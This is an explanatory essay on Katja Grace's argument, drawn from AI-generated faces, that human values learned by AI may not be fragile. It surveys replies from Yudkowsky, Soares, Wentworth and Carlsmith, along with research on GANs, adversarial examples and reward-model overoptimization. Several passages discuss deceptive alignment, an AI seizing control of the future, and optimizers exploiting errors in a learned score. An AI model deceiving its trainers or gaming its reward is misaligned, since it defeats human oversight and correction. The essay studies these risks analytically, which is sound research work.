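# Katja Grace's argument from AI-generated faces that human value may not be fragile

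## The argument from generated faces

Katja Grace is a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-term effects of artificial intelligence. In 2022 she published a list of weak points in the usual argument that superhuman AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. One entry compares human values with human faces. Machine learning, which fits a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, already produces pictures of faces that look right. Grace suggests that it might learn human values about as well, and that the remaining errors might then be harmless.

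In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace first lays out the argument she questions. It has three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals; the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe; and such systems could take control of the future. The comparison with faces bears on the second step, which rests partly on value fragility, the claim that a future steered by values slightly different from human ones would contain almost nothing of worth. Grace's text is dated 31 August 2022 and appeared on the forum LessWrong that October.

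### "Value is Fragile"

The claim goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong. His essay *Value is Fragile* first appeared on 29 January 2009, according to a later LessWrong rerun. It argues that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit human morality in detail, along with the standards people use to revise that morality. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he could not understand, but he predicts that a future cut off from human values would be dull.

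His best-known example is boredom. Imagine a mind that has nearly the whole of human value but lacks the human dislike of doing the same thing again and again. Such a mind, Yudkowsky writes, would find one highly optimized experience and replay it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach. He adds two more cases. In one, the mind wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend and has done neither. In the other, the mind cares about everything people care about except conscious experience, and it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. (He admits that he does not know whether this last case is possible.)

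Yudkowsky thinks that even a very intelligent mind would not notice the mistake, because intelligence does not by itself produce human boredom. He has in mind an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Most agents that try to get the highest expected number would explore only as much as exploring helped them do so, and would then repeat the best option they had found. Evolution happened to give humans a desire for novelty for its own sake. If an agent's utility function lacks that desire, nothing else in the agent will supply it. Yudkowsky concludes that people cannot give up control of the future and still end up with anything of value.

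Yudkowsky says that more than one possible "single blow" would be fatal, though not every error would be. He does not repeat the full defence of the thesis, which he says rests on about three quarters of his earlier posts. The essay itself therefore supports the thesis mainly with examples, and Grace challenges those examples.

### Grace's reply

Set out as premises, her reply runs roughly as follows.

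1. Each of Yudkowsky's examples sets a whole component of value to zero.
2. A system that learns values from a large body of data will make small errors instead of dropping a component.
3. Face generators are evidence for this. They learned faces from data, and they do not leave out noses.
4. Around a person's values lies a large region of slightly different values that are also good by that person's lights.
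5. So a learned value function could easily land in that region, and the future it steers toward could be about as good as the best utopia.

In her first premise, Grace objects to the word "fragile", which normally describes something that a light knock would break. She thinks Yudkowsky's examples show that value does not survive having parts of it removed. Faces could be called fragile on the same grounds, she points out, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Her description fits the examples, though not quite the whole essay, because Yudkowsky also warns of values "disturbed in the wrong dimension", which sounds more like a small change than the removal of a part. But he gives no example of a small disturbance that ruins everything, and Grace reports that she cannot think of one either.

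On the second premise, Grace writes that omitting the nose is the mistake of "a child drawing a face from memory", and omitting boredom is the mistake of "a person trying to write down human values from memory". She guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the actual plan in 2009, and that people kept the lesson after the plan changed. She writes that deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks, "can learn what faces look like better than you can".

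She supports the third premise with This Person Does Not Exist, a website that shows a new computer-generated face each time it loads. She reproduces eight of its faces, which she says she did not select, and all eight look like ordinary people. She also reports one exception from her own visits, a person whose face was "neon green goo", and guesses that engineers could make such cases very rare if they cared to. Eight faces are a small sample. Even if one in four of the site's faces were deformed, eight random faces would all look normal about one time in ten. Her broader remark that almost none of the site's faces are blatantly misshapen is stronger evidence, and later experiments are relevant to it.

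The faces support premise 2, but only by analogy. They don't support premise 4, which concerns how much value survives a small error, not how small the error is. Grace states premise 4 and the conclusion as part of a sketch of what the world would look like if her objection held. She argues separately that AI values may be close to human values, again using faces as evidence. She thinks an AI that learned her values as well as it learns faces might carry them out better than she does.

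Grace presents the faces argument under the heading "Maybe value isn't fragile", as one of many "gaps", or places where she does not know what completes the argument for existential risk from AI. Someone may already have filled this gap, and she may expect that it can be filled. She makes an exception in the faces argument for AI systems that merely pretend to have the values their trainers want. At the end of the list, she still regards existential risk from AI as a reasonable concern, but she cannot see how anyone comes to think it overwhelmingly likely.

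### The earlier version

Grace had used the comparison before, in her 2019 post *But exactly how complex and fragile*. The post compares two ways of making pictures of faces: writing a description by hand and generating pictures from it, or using machine learning on examples. Forgetting to say that consciousness is good, she writes, is like forgetting to say that faces have nostrils. She thinks that what a modern system learns about faces, though imperfect, would more likely meet her standard for "very facelike", at least most of the time. She is also not sure that writing values down is hopeless. A hundred people working on the description for a hundred years might come fairly close, she suggests, whereas the familiar examples of failure come from a writer who spent perhaps an hour imagining how someone more careless would fail.

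In 2019, however, Grace put more weight on whether an AI would take over the world suddenly than on the faces. If it did not, people could keep correcting it, and the question would be how fast they could do so compared with how fast AI gained influence. She observed that the world already contains many powerful things with the wrong goals, including corporations, and many forces that restrain them, such as law and social pressure.

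The 2022 version removes the faces from that setting. It adds the objection to the word "fragile", the child's drawing, an explanation of why people believed the claim in the first place, and pictures that readers can inspect. Its passage on fragility doesn't appeal to correction, so the argument relies more on the analogy and has to rest on the error being small and the acceptable region being large.

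### How the site makes a face

The site uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, from a family named StyleGAN that researchers at the chip company Nvidia built. A GAN consists of two neural networks, which, as Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, describe it, engineers pit against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator tries to tell real images from generated ones. Training goes like this:

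1. The computer draws a list of random numbers and feeds it to the generator, which turns the list into a grid of coloured pixels. At first the result is noise.
2. The discriminator receives a mixture of these images and real photographs, and gives each one a score for how likely it is to be real.
3. The training program adjusts the discriminator so that its scores separate the two groups better.
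4. It then adjusts the generator so that its images get higher scores from the discriminator.
5. The cycle repeats a very large number of times.

In the original form of the method, both networks work on a single quantity:

average of log D(x) over real photographs x, plus average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs z.

Here G(z) is the image that the generator makes from the random numbers z, and D is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that an image is real. Training adjusts D to increase the quantity and G to decrease it. In the ideal end state, the generated images have the same distribution as the photographs, and the best possible discriminator outputs one half for every image.

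The generator is therefore trained to maximize a learned score, but step 3 keeps correcting that score. If the generator produces images that score well without looking like faces, the next round of training trains the discriminator to reject them by comparing them with real photographs.

Once training is over, the site no longer needs the discriminator. It draws fresh random numbers, runs the generator once and shows the result. This is called sampling, which means drawing a typical example from a learned distribution. Different sorts of face come up roughly as often as they did in the photographs. Maximizing instead means searching for the input that gets the highest score, whether or not anything like it appeared among the examples.

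Errors in a learned score affect random sampling and maximisation very differently. Suppose the score is accurate for every image in a collection of a million except one, a smear of colour that wrongly gets the highest score. Someone drawing images at random will get the smear about once in a million draws, while someone choosing the highest-scoring image will get it every time.

Grace's faces are samples, whereas the mind in Yudkowsky's boredom example is a maximizer. A commenter on her 2019 post had already raised this problem, predicting that any maximizer would find and exploit "bugs" in its model of human morality, and Nate Soares's reply to the 2022 text relies on the same difference. Grace doubts that AI systems will be maximizers in the strict sense. She defines utility maximization as always doing what maximizes a particular utility function, given one's beliefs, and notes that no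 physical system could carry out the computation, so real agents can only approximate it, some much more closely than others.

### Whether people can tell the difference

Premise 3 is a factual claim, and psychologists have tested a similar one. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed 124 White American adults 100 White faces, 50 real and 50 generated by StyleGAN2, one at a time, and asked whether each was human or computer-generated. The participants judged 65.9 percent of the generated faces to be human, against 51.1 percent of the real ones. Guessing would give 50 percent for both. The participants were responding to some real difference between the two sets, but they mistook signs that a face was generated for signs that it was human. Those who made the most errors on generated faces tended to be the most confident.

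Miller and colleagues found the same effect when they reanalysed an earlier experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid with 315 participants. The participants judged 69.5 percent of the generated White faces to be human, and 52.2 percent of the real ones. For faces that were not White, the figures were 50.5 and 51.3 percent, so participants judged generated and real faces to be human about equally often. Miller and colleagues attribute the difference between White and other faces to StyleGAN2's training data, in which about 69 percent of the faces were White. If values are like faces in this respect too, an AI system would best learn the values most common in its training data.

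People have mostly continued to mistake faces from newer generators for real ones. In a study by Gray and colleagues using StyleGAN3, two groups of about 60 ordinary participants spotted only 30 and 31 percent of the generated faces. Even "super-recognizers", people exceptionally good at recognizing faces, spotted only 41 percent. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, used a different technique. They had ChatGPT and the image model DALL·E produce a fictional counterpart for each of 96 photographs, then adjusted the colour, contrast and blur to match. Their 110 participants classified 43 percent of the images correctly, which is worse than guessing.

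By contrast, participants in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) got 65.48 percent right. The study showed 172 people aged 18 to 30 20 real faces and 20 from Adobe's image generator Firefly, each for under three seconds. Unlike Kramer and colleagues' participants, they had first studied labelled examples of both kinds and practised with feedback. The images also came from a different generator, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

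Even this last result favours Grace's argument. If the generated faces lacked noses, people looking for fakes would be right more than two times in three. But the experiments do not show how often a generator produces green goo, because the researchers chose their images. Miller and colleagues used a set from which obvious rendering faults had already been removed, which was reasonable because people who use such faces online screen them too. Gray and colleagues wanted faulty images for a training exercise and found some, including one StyleGAN3 face with a tooth in the exact middle of its mouth and another with three incisors instead of four. So a face generator does sometimes leave a part out, though a missing incisor hardly spoils a face. Pictures of faces cannot show whether some part of human value could be missing and as hard to notice as that incisor, yet matter as much as a nose.

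The small errors also tend in one direction, toward the average. In a second experiment, Miller and colleagues had 610 people rate the same faces on 14 qualities, without telling them that any were artificial. Participants rated the generated faces as more average, more familiar and more attractive than the real ones, and as less memorable. Using only these ratings, a simple classifier distinguished generated faces from real ones with 94 percent accuracy. The generated faces clearly differed from real faces as a group, even though they fooled people individually.

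A test that shows one face at a time cannot detect a lack of variety. A generator that produced the same flawless face from every list of random numbers would pass all of these experiments. Engineers call this well-known fault mode collapse. It resembles Yudkowsky's boredom example much more closely than a missing nose does, because his imagined future repeats a single excellent moment. Reloading This Person Does Not Exist shows that it does not have this fault, which counts in Grace's favour. But that evidence comes from comparing many faces, and generated faces match real people less well as a group than they do individually.

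## How close a learned value has to be

Grace uses d for the gap between the values an AI ends up with and the human values its trainers were aiming at. She argues that d does not have to be zero for the AI to be safe, and that it may be small enough.

### Grace's case for a tolerable gap

Grace argues that an AI's values need not be perfect. Humans would probably still differ somewhat in their values however long they reflected, so "human values" covers a region in the space of possible values. If an AI's values fell inside that region, she argues, a future it controlled would be no worse in expectation than one controlled by some other human. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on arbitrary details of how they reflected, so a slightly misaligned AI could match one version of that person. A larger region contains values whose holders behave tolerably given the right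 incentives, as even very bad people mostly do. She expects this larger region to shrink as the creatures holding those values become more capable.

Grace adds that the region need not be equally wide in every direction, and that in some directions the tolerance could be zero. She also notes that being no worse than rule by a stranger may be a low standard. Someone whose own values would produce a far better future, and who expected some share in shaping it, could still lose a great deal. She doubts that this is the usual situation, and says that anyone in it should worry about problems more general than AI.

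She then considers how large d will be. Training on a finite number of examples will leave some error in the learned function. Deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves as its trainers want only because this serves other goals, could make d almost any size. If trainers avoid that, she finds it plausible that d is very small. People also seem to learn many of their values from examples, so an AI's errors might be about as large as the differences between people, and more data would reduce them. The things AI has learned so far, including faces, look close to the originals.

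Grace looks for a small error in an AI's values that would be a disaster. She considers a slightly different concept of justice, and a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy. She also imagines an AI that takes human inaction as a sign that people want everything to stay as it is, and so crushes any attempt at improvement. That last case sounds fairly bad, and more data of the same kind would not obviously correct it, because the AI has misread what the data mean.

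The comparison with human learning also has a weakness. People learn from examples with nearly the same kind of brain and body. A neural network is built differently, so even if its errors were no larger than the differences between people, it could differ from people in ways that they hardly differ from each other.

### Close by whose measure?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected to Grace's 2019 post because nobody has defined how to measure the distance. Outcomes that are close in human concepts may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, and outcomes that are close in the network may be disastrously different to a human. Value might be quite robust by the human measure, but nobody knows how to write that measure down, and Wentworth is confident that value is fragile by many mathematically simple measures.

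Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that machine learning can learn the measure as well. He noted that simple hand-written rules for vision or speech would also be fragile, yet machine learning handles both tasks well. Wentworth answered that a network can become very good at predicting hidden pixels without grouping things as people do. Shah attributed the known mismatches to limited data. He expected a system to learn roughly the human concept of a tree if it was trained on richer images, with touch and perhaps sound, and could act on the world and see what happened.

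Wentworth accepted this for trees but did not expect it to carry over to values, for three reasons. First, values depend partly on what people would want in situations that never arise. Second, a tree is a cluster of similar arrangements of matter, and recognizing the cluster helps a system predict the world, but a system could predict the world well without treating anything as having goals. Third, people mostly agree about what a tree is, but they disagree about values and even about what sort of thing values are.

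Shah and Wentworth eventually found that they were answering different questions. Shah was predicting what would happen, while Wentworth wanted a way to verify that a network had learned the right concepts, and thought that a method without one was useless for safety. He compared the problem to building the world's largest bridge, where an engineer would not rely on the record of smaller bridges without running simulations. Another participant objected that verification is only a means, and that what matters is whether the world is saved. Grace's argument is a prediction like Shah's, so Wentworth's demand for verification doesn't show that it is false, but it does affect how far anyone should rely on it.

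Later experiments support Shah's prediction for objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million judgments by people and two AI models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, about which of three objects was the odd one out. The judgments covered 1,854 objects. The researchers worked out a 66-dimensional map of similarity for each group, and the models' maps aligned strongly with the human one. However, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that a language model's concepts diverged from human judgments on some visual dimensions. Neither result concerns values, where Wentworth expected the agreement to stop.

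Faces provide a small test of his worry, because engineers routinely use a network's representation to measure how close generated faces are to real ones. The standard measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A program runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through an image-recognition network called Inception-v3, then compares the averages and spread of the resulting features. A lower score means a closer match.

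Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FID*, compared this measure with human judgment. They showed 20 people 720 photographs and 720 generated faces for about a third of a second each, and asked whether each was real. The generated faces came from stages of training with FID scores between 4.68 and 20.84. Broadly, the lower the score, the more often people judged the faces real. But they also found what they call systematic blind spots in FID, especially for glasses and skin texture. Badly drawn glasses made a face look fake even when the FID score was good, and well-drawn glasses made faces convincing even when it was poor.

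The finding is limited because the researchers identified these patterns by inspecting selected images and tested only one generator. FID also describes a whole set of images, so one bad pair of glasses from a good generator does not prove the measure wrong. Still, a learned measure can rank faces well overall yet give too little weight to a detail that people notice at once. The same flaw in a measure of value would matter more if the neglected detail were something like boredom.

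### Distance as lost value

Ronny Fernandez suggested a definition that avoids the choice between representations. He was discussing Grace's 2022 text with Ege Erdil, who disliked describing the difference between two sets of values with a single number. If they differ in any material way, Erdil said, there will be some possible world about which they differ a lot. Fernandez proposed imagining that each utility function in turn had complete control of the universe:

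d(U, V) = U(best outcome by U) − U(best outcome by V).

Here U is the true utility function and V is the one that replaces it. Regret is the value lost, as measured by U, when an agent maximizes V instead. It is zero if the outcome that maximizes V also maximizes U, no matter how differently the two functions rank other outcomes. Regret can also change when the two functions swap roles. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist loses nothing if a paperclip maximizer takes charge, but the maximizer loses almost everything if that person takes charge.

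Erdil replied that by this definition he would expect d to be very large even between himself and Fernandez. Fernandez agreed, though he guessed that d would be smaller between them than between himself and a random person. If they are right, Grace can't use regret as her measure and also treat the differences between people as small.

Regret does give her one firm guarantee. Suppose V never differs from U by more than ε on any outcome. Let x be the best outcome by U and y the best by V. Then

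U(y) ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ U(x) − 2ε,

so the regret is at most 2ε, no matter how hard the AI optimizes. The condition is demanding, because it covers every outcome the AI could bring about, including those unlike anything in the training examples.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, study how to measure the distance between reward functions, which score a program's actions as it learns by trial and error. They show that two functions can be very close by a crude measure, the square root of the summed squared differences between their scores, and still rank behaviours in exactly opposite order. This happens when one function is a tiny multiple of some goal and the other is the same multiple with a minus sign. Their own measures first remove differences that don't affect how a function ranks behaviours, then put both functions on a common scale and compare them. The resulting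 distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, so a small distance guarantees a small loss.

The distance between a learned function and the true one can therefore be calculated, but only with the true function in hand, and nobody has that for human values. Skalse and colleagues point out that testing the learned function on fresh examples is no substitute, because the test covers only one kind of example and optimization leads to others. Looking at a page of generated faces has the same limitation.

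### A worked example

Wentworth later sketched a toy model of how the same error can be harmless or costly. Near its best point, a smooth utility function looks like the top of a hill that may be steeper in some directions than in others. Take

u = 100 − 100a² − b²,

where a and b measure how far the world departs from the ideal in two respects. The best outcome is a = 0, b = 0, with a value of 100. An AI that aims for b = 0.5 by mistake loses 0.25. One that aims for a = 0.5 loses 25, a hundred times as much for an error of the same size.

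The outcomes that lose at most one point form a narrow ellipse, reaching 1 along b but only 0.1 along a. This matches Grace's remark that the acceptable region need not be equally wide in every direction. Her argument from human differences could fail if the region has this shape. Suppose people differ from one another by up to 1 along b and hardly at all along a. They would lose little under one another's ideals, but an AI with an error of 0.5 along a would still lose 25 points.

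Wentworth's point about measurement applies here too. If we replace a with A = 10a, the function becomes 100 − A² − b². Equal errors in A and b now lower the function by the same amount, so the special sensitivity disappears, even though only the scale of measurement has changed and the values are the same.

A small extension of the model supports Grace's distinction between removing a component and getting it slightly wrong. Suppose limited resources force a + b = 1, so the AI must trade one shortfall against the other, and it has learned the wrong weight for a.

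| Weight the AI gives to a² (true weight 100) | True value of the outcome it chooses | Loss compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.01 | 0 |
| 50 | 99.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 74.75 | 24.26 |
| 0 | 0 | 99.01 |

Almost no value is lost if the weight is halved, but all of it is lost if the weight is zero. Putting too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy is this kind of error, so under the model Grace seems right to be relaxed about it. A slightly different concept of justice is more like a misplaced ideal, which can lose a lot of value if it is off in a direction where value falls steeply. Wentworth himself said that the model has a very long list of problems. One is that it assumes value falls smoothly, which excludes the sudden drop that believers in value fragility have in mind.

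### Who is steering, and how hard

In a review of the 2019 post, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks that both Grace and her commenters left something out. He treats value fragility as a measure of how much worse the future becomes, by human standards, when the motives of those who shape it change in a given way. That depends on how the world turns motives into outcomes. A superintelligent maximizer and a milder optimizer could produce very different futures from the same flawed picture of human values. Turner also imagines recommendation algorithms arriving in a society that already managed such systems well. People there would have kept firmer control of their attention, and errors in the algorithms would have mattered less.

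According to Turner, people who agree about the distance can still disagree about whether value is fragile because they expect different scenarios. Someone who expects one maximizer to take over quickly will call value fragile, while someone who expects many AI systems under decent incentives will not. Wentworth preferred to leave such scenarios out of the definition and ask under which measures of distance value is fragile, so that the answer could be reused. He conceded that the scenario determines which measure matters. In a sudden takeover, the relevant measure would be the AI's own sense of what is similar, and in an economy of AI-run companies it might be profit.

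Turner's account partly supports Grace's argument. Her 2019 post relied on people being able to keep correcting AI systems, and a given d does less damage when they can. But Turner's account also means that no value of d is safe in itself, because the same error could be tolerable in an assistant that asks permission before doing anything drastic but ruinous in a system that nobody can stop.

### Fragility between people

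The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), looks for a general argument behind Yudkowsky's examples. He notes Grace's complaint that they involve rather special changes, but quotes a broader claim Yudkowsky makes elsewhere, that if you start mutating an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result falls off rapidly. This claim does not answer Grace directly, because random changes to a description are not much like the errors of a system trained on examples.

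The closest thing Carlsmith has found to a formal argument is a version of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to diverge from its target when someone optimizes hard for the measure.

1. A slightly wrong utility function agrees fairly well with the true one across a limited range of familiar outcomes.
2. Extreme optimization searches a far larger range, where the agreement breaks down.
3. The outcome that scores highest on the wrong function is then, by the true one, no better than a random outcome.
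4. A random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to humans.

Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down in step 2. His main observation is that the argument applies to any two sets of values that differ slightly, including those of two people, and not just to AI. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of perfect experiences inside a machine, but Yudkowsky thinks these values would destroy everything worthwhile. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday cases. Given unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Taken to its limit, the argument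 would imply that each person should trust only themselves as they are at this moment.

Carlsmith rejects that conclusion. He thinks many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer would. One could avoid the conclusion by supposing that humans would converge on the same values after reflection, but he calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. In a later essay, he gives simpler reasons why value might not be fragile. An agent that cares even a little about how things go by other people's standards may leave them quite well off, especially if what they want takes few resources.

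If value is fragile between humans, Grace can still say that a slightly misaligned AI is no worse than a human stranger with the same power. But she can no longer claim that values close to her own would also lead to futures she considers good, because other people's values are close to hers and would lead to futures she would find nearly worthless. Her opponents would have to accept that handing the future to almost any human would also be a catastrophe. Much of the danger would then come from giving anyone so much power, which is why Carlsmith suggests seeing the problem partly as one of the balance of power. He warns that dividing power among many AI systems would not solve the problem if none of them cares about people.

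If small differences in values between humans are not disastrous, those who fear AI have to explain why similar differences would be disastrous in an AI trained on human examples. They could point to the biology that people share, but that would be a claim about the direction of an AI's errors, which general reasoning about small differences does not establish. Grace also has to show that training prevents errors in the directions where a small error loses much of the value. Normal-looking faces are weak evidence of that, because the generator produced them without searching for extremes.

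## What happens when a learned score is maximized

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, responded on Twitter to Grace's 2022 text. He answered the faces argument with "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". When someone asked what he meant, he granted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but said the most facelike thing they could come up with would not look much like a human face.

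A commenter on the 2019 post had proposed the same test with cats, which was to find the image that a classifier (a network that sorts pictures into categories) rates as most catlike and see whether people think it looks like a cat. If they do, the commenter reasoned, the perfect utopia according to machine learning might be pretty good too. The commenter had already come across some discouraging evidence in *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert. *Feature Visualization* describes adjusting images step by step to make part of a network respond as strongly as possible. Without further restrictions, this produced noise and meaningless fine patterns.

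### The dispute over the most facelike face

On LessWrong, commenters took Soares to mean the image that a discriminator or classifier would score highest, but they disagreed about whether that was the right test. One commenter doubted it because nobody uses a face generator that way, and suggested looking at the most probable face instead. A generator like StyleGAN starts from random numbers that cluster around zero, so setting them all to zero gives the most probable input. The commenter posted the result, which was a normal face. This test is slightly more demanding than it sounds, because 512 such random numbers are almost never all close to zero, but it doesn't involve searching for a high score.

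Another commenter replied that a planner needs the highest-scoring outcome rather than the most probable one. Someone who wants a really good essay doesn't care about the most probable essay, which is a single word or, after correcting for length, the same word repeated. They need a reliable way to tell good essays from bad ones. A function that rates futures must also tell good from bad reliably, because its purpose is to pick futures with high ratings. It is much harder to make a function reliable under that kind of selection than on typical cases.

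A third commenter objected that modern generators don't maximize a face score. Diffusion models start from noise and remove it step by step, and more computation makes the picture more realistic rather than more extreme. The commenter thought that future AI systems might plan in a similar way, with one network proposing realistic plans and another judging them. If the judging network were too weak, the system would produce a realistic but bad plan, like an image generator that returns a realistic picture of a corpse when the user asked for a happy person. This may well be a better account of how such a system would fail, but it is hardly reassuring, because a workable plan for something terrible is more dangerous than a nonsensical one.

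The critics answered that copying a distribution can't exceed human performance, because a system that only predicts what people would do proposes only plans that people would think of. To do better, engineers usually turn to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well. The critics also pointed out that Grace's faces came from a GAN, which has a discriminator, and predicted that a search for the image the discriminator rates most realistic would produce something horrifying. Their opponent replied that people can choose not to run that search. Another commenter made much the same prediction but admitted to not having tried it.

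One participant thought that Soares had missed the point. On this participant's reading, Grace claimed that learned models of faces leave nothing important out, and the success of machine learning supports that. She did not claim that a face recognizer would withstand a determined search. This is a fair reading of her text, and it defends her premise that learning produces small errors. It does not defend her conclusion, because an AI that uses learned values to choose among possible futures is selecting for a high score.

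### Ten bad plans in a million

Suppose an AI can choose among 1,000,000 plans, and its learned score is right about all but ten of them. Those ten are terrible, but the score rates them highest. The score is 99.999 percent accurate, and someone who tested it on 1,000 random plans would have a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. Yet an AI that picks the highest-scoring plan will always pick a terrible one, while a random choice would be terrible only once in 100,000 times.

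In intermediate cases, the AI looks at n random plans and takes the one with the highest score. It picks a bad plan whenever the sample includes at least one of the ten bad plans, and the chance of that is roughly 1 − (1 − n/1,000,000)¹⁰.

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a bad plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% |
| 100,000 | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

The same score can therefore be safe in a weak system and ruinous in a strong one, even though nobody has changed it.

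The example assumes that the worst errors are at the top of the ranking. Errors that make good plans look bad would do much less harm. However, selecting for a high score does favour plans whose value the score overestimates, which is the mechanism behind Goodhart's law. If the learned score is V = U + E, where U is the true value of a plan and E is the error, then a plan with a very high V probably has a high U, but probably also a high E.

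How much this matters depends on how large the biggest errors are. If U and E are independent and follow the same bell curve, then on average half of the amount by which a plan's score exceeds the mean is true value. The top-scoring plan in a million would then have a true value about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.9 if the score were perfect. The AI would still do far better than by choosing at random. If a few errors are enormous, as in the example of the ten plans, they determine which plan scores highest, and U hardly matters. Goodhart's law alone therefore does not show that maximizing a slightly wrong score leads to disaster.

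### Images that exploit a classifier

Adversarial examples, which are inputs that look ordinary to people but that a network badly misreads, show that enormous errors exist. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 LessWrong essay, explains how to make one. Training calculates how to change the network's internal settings so that its answers improve. The same calculation, applied to a picture's pixels, shows how to change the picture so that the answers get worse. Making some pixels slightly darker and others slightly lighter in this way can make the classifier confident in an absurd answer.

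Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied a very simple version in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018). They trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a larger one of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million random points. But its learned boundary was a stretched ellipsoid that cut through the spheres in most directions, so it misclassified some points on both. A search could find these points even though random testing had not. This resembles the example of the ten plans, except that the researchers did not put the errors there.

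Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), found that some of these errors come from patterns that help classify ordinary pictures, though people don't notice them. They trained a network only on altered pictures, such as pictures of birds changed so that another classifier took them for bicycles and then labelled as bicycles. The network still did well on ordinary pictures of both, so the patterns that fooled the first classifier must help tell birds from bicycles. More data of the same kind would not teach a network to ignore a pattern that helps it predict the labels, which matters for Grace's hope that more data will shrink the errors.

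Training against the errors works better. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), looked for network settings θ that minimize

the average, over training images x with labels y, of the largest loss L(θ, x + δ, y) for any change δ of size at most ε.

At each step, the program searches for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. On handwritten digits, the resulting classifier kept working until the changes were quite large, and by then they mostly made sense to people, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4. The classifier remained vulnerable to some other methods of attack.

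In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained classifiers to resist changes to an image of size 1, 3 or 10, then searched for changes of up to 30 that would alter the classifiers' answers. Two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130 on this scale. When people saw the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds, their answers changed too, whereas random changes of size 30 made no difference.

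*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), by Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, comes closest to answering Soares directly. They started from a blurry random image and changed it to raise a robust classifier's score for a category, such as a breed of dog. This produced recognizable pictures of that category. So high-scoring images can look natural if engineers train the scorer to resist small changes to the image. But the search stayed within a set distance of its starting point, so these were not the highest-scoring images possible.

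*Ironing Out the Squiggles* treats the results of Gaziv and colleagues as evidence in an older disagreement. In 2018, Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by the usual methods would keep "weird squiggles" however much computing power people added, and that a powerful intelligence could find them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that larger networks with more data could learn to resist attacks that exploit such squiggles. The essay leans toward Christiano's view but leaves the question open. It also warns that a function that is nearly always right on natural inputs is not safe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones.

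Madry's method is also harder to apply to values than to pictures. It assumes that a picture very close to a photograph of a dog is still a picture of a dog, so the program can label millions of altered images without asking anyone. But a small change can make a good plan terrible, so the program cannot reuse the old label for an altered plan. One commenter on the essay noted that asking people to judge each new case is slow and expensive, and that people may make exploitable mistakes too. The designers must also decide in advance which changes to train against, which is hard when the search covers everything a superhuman AI could do.

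### Models trained hard against a learned reward

Language models are a more direct test, because developers routinely train them against a learned score. Developers ask people which of two answers is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Then they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model gives high scores.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a learned score is optimized too far. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized answers against them, and checked the results with the large model. At first both scores rose. With more optimization, the smaller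 model's score kept rising while the large model's score levelled off and fell.

They tried two methods. In one, the program generates n answers and keeps the one that the small model rates highest. The gain by the large model's score then roughly follows

gain = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a different formula. Larger reward models and more training data put off the decline, which supports Grace's view that better learning helps. On the other hand, it did not remove the decline, and the smaller model's own score gave no sign of when to stop. The experiment can't say how bad the far end would be for human values, since it concerned the quality of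 short answers and the judge was itself a network.

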